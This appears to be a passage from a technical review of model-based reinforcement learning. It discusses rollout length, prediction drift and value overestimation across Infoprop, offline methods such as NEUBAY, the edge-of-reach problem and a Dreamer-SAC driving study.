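After each refit of the model, Infoprop computes the entropy of a one-step prediction for every stored real transition. It does this separately for each state variable, and uses the results to set two limits. A rollout stops as soon as any variable exceeds either of them:

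- the entropy of a single step may not exceed the 99th percentile of the values on real data
- the total over the rollout may not exceed 100 times the 1st percentile

A rollout could therefore last 100 steps if every prediction were as certain as the best 1% on real data. If a typical step loses three times as much information, the rollout ends after about 33 steps. Frauenknecht and colleagues used the same settings for all their tasks.

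On Hopper, after 120,000 real steps, MBPO's simulated values for one state variable spread widely within its 11-step rollouts. MACURA's values stayed closer to the real distribution, but its rollouts were capped at 10 steps. Infoprop's rollouts remained consistent with the real data for up to 100 steps. When all three methods could run for 100 steps, MACURA's rollouts also became inconsistent, a weakness that the 10-step cap had hidden.

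Policies trained with Infoprop performed at least as well as MACURA's and much better than MBPO's. Infoprop's rollouts were considerably longer on average in every main task except Ant. Since both the predictions and the stopping rule changed, the comparison doesn't show how much the extra length contributed.

#### When cleaner data made learning less stable

On Humanoid, a simulated person with many joints, Infoprop's performance became unstable late in training. Its rollouts still matched the real data, which suggests the problem lay in the learner.

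An experiment on Hopper supports this. Lowering the single-step limit from the 99th to the 97th percentile produced the most accurate simulated data but unstable returns, while raising it to the 99.99th percentile made learning more stable. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that returns become unstable because the value function overfits and then loses its ability to adapt. Adding layer normalisation to the policy and value networks stabilised learning even at the strict limit.

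Infoprop also assumes that the ensemble's combined prediction is unbiased at every state the rollout reaches. If all the networks err in the same direction, Infoprop will remove their disagreement but keep the shared error.

### Learning from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recordings and can't test its policy before using it. This makes an overestimated action more dangerous, because no new experience will correct it. Most methods combine short rollouts with some form of caution. A common form subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

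$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,U(s,a),$$

where $U$ is the disagreement between the networks and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the networks' disagreement about the overrated plan in the earlier example with 1,000 plans is 5. With $\lambda=0.5$, its predicted reward falls from 12 to 9.5, below the best plan's 10, so the planner chooses correctly, provided it penalises the best plan by less than 0.5.

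The penalty also discourages actions that are good but rare in the data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* illustrates this with two slot machines. The data covers only the first, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's uncertainty about the second is about ten times as large, so a strong enough penalty makes the agent play the first machine forever, even if the second pays out 90% of the time.

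Their alternative is to treat each network as one possible version of the world and maximise the average return over all of them. The agent has a memory, so it can learn to try the second machine briefly and then commit to the better one. It does slightly worse than the cautious agent when the second machine is worse, because it uses a few plays on the trial, and much better when the second machine is better. Playing a machine doesn't change it, so this example involves no drift.

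### Values at the edge of a short rollout

Short rollouts have their own problem in offline reinforcement learning, which *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formalises. When rollouts start from recorded states and last exactly $k$ steps, a state is edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at step $k$ but no policy can reach it earlier.

Suppose the recordings cover the first ten cells of a corridor, the agent moves one cell per step, and every rollout starts in a recorded cell and lasts five steps. Cell 15 can appear only as the last state of a rollout. The agent uses cell 15's value to update cell 14, but it never simulates an action from cell 15, so it never updates that value. If the initial estimate for cell 15 is too high, the error spreads back from cell 14 to the recorded cells, and the agent learns to head for cell 15.

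The mechanism resembles the hallucinated values described earlier, but cell 15 can be a valid state. The problem would remain even with a perfect model, because it depends only on where rollouts start and stop. An agent with access to the real corridor could walk to cell 15 and correct the estimate, which may help explain why short rollouts worked so well for MBPO.

### The case for rollouts of hundreds of steps

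Ni and colleagues respond by making rollouts much longer. In a $k$-step rollout, the learned value of the last state has weight $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64, and 0.006 after 512. Overestimating the last state's value by 10 therefore adds 9.5 to the starting state's value after 5 steps, but only 0.06 after 512. With 512 steps, the estimate depends almost entirely on predicted rewards, which may be less biased than the learned value if the model generalises well.

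Their algorithm, NEUBAY, starts rollouts from any point in a recording and gives the agent the real history up to that point. It uses one of its networks for the whole rollout, so the agent experiences one consistent version of the world. A rollout stops when the networks' disagreement exceeds a threshold based on how much they disagree on recorded state-action pairs. Stopping doesn't count as the end of the task, so the value function still estimates the later rewards. The model also uses the layer normalisation described earlier.

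NEUBAY's rollouts routinely lasted 64 to 512 steps. Versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values, while longer rollouts lowered the estimates and improved the policy. Across 33 data sets from the standard D4RL and NeoRL collections, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and set new best results on 7. On the realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data, and with medium-quality data that covered a moderate range of behaviour.

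These findings are consistent with Janner and colleagues' result that 200-step rollouts made policies worse. MBPO's agent could correct its values with new real data, so it had less to gain from reducing the weight of the value function. Its long rollouts also lacked NEUBAY's uncertainty limit. NEUBAY benefits from having exact information about when a task ends, for instance because a robot has fallen, so it doesn't have to simulate what happens afterward.

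### State and reward error in a driving model

*Dreamer-SAC* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures drift and policy performance in the same system. Its world model predicts latent states for a simulated car from camera images, distance readings and the car's own motion. The agent trains on real transitions and on model rollouts that start from real states, run for $H$ steps and end with a learned value estimate.

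Drift was measured in rollouts that started from 512 recorded trajectories and used the recorded actions. Cosine similarity between the predicted and real latent states (1 means they point in the same direction, 0 that they are perpendicular) fell from 0.438 after one step to 0.371 after five. Over the same steps, the average absolute error in the predicted reward rose from 0.855 to 3.698.

So most of the mismatch in the latent state was present after a single step, before any prediction had been fed back. Part of it may come from random sampling in the latent state, which would make even two rollouts of a perfect model differ. The reward error grows more strongly, but rare events could account for much of that growth. A crash reduces the reward by 40 points, so wrongly predicting one in fewer than a tenth of the rollouts would be enough to produce an average error of 3.7. Li and colleagues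 did find that the model predicted extreme negative rewards too often.

Drift is probably larger during training than in the test, because the policy chooses its actions from predicted states during training. Choosing actions this way greatly increased the error in Lambert and colleagues' robot tests.

The agent's average return was −2.6 without rollouts, because the car learned to stand still and avoid collisions. It peaked at 371.4 with five-step rollouts and fell to 285.6 with 20. The value estimates were highest at 20 steps, even though the policy was worse than at five.

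This is the opposite of what Ni and colleagues observed, but 20 steps may be too few for their argument to apply. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Li and colleagues used, the final value estimate still has a weight of 0.82 after 20 steps. Li and colleagues' rollouts also have a fixed length, with no limit on uncertainty.

The horizon also determines how much of the training data is simulated, because every real transition starts a rollout of $H$ steps. The simulated share is 83% with five steps and 95% with 20, so the lower return could come from a smaller share of real data as well as from drift. Varying rollout length while keeping the simulated share constant would separate the two effects. All these results come from one type of road in one simulator.
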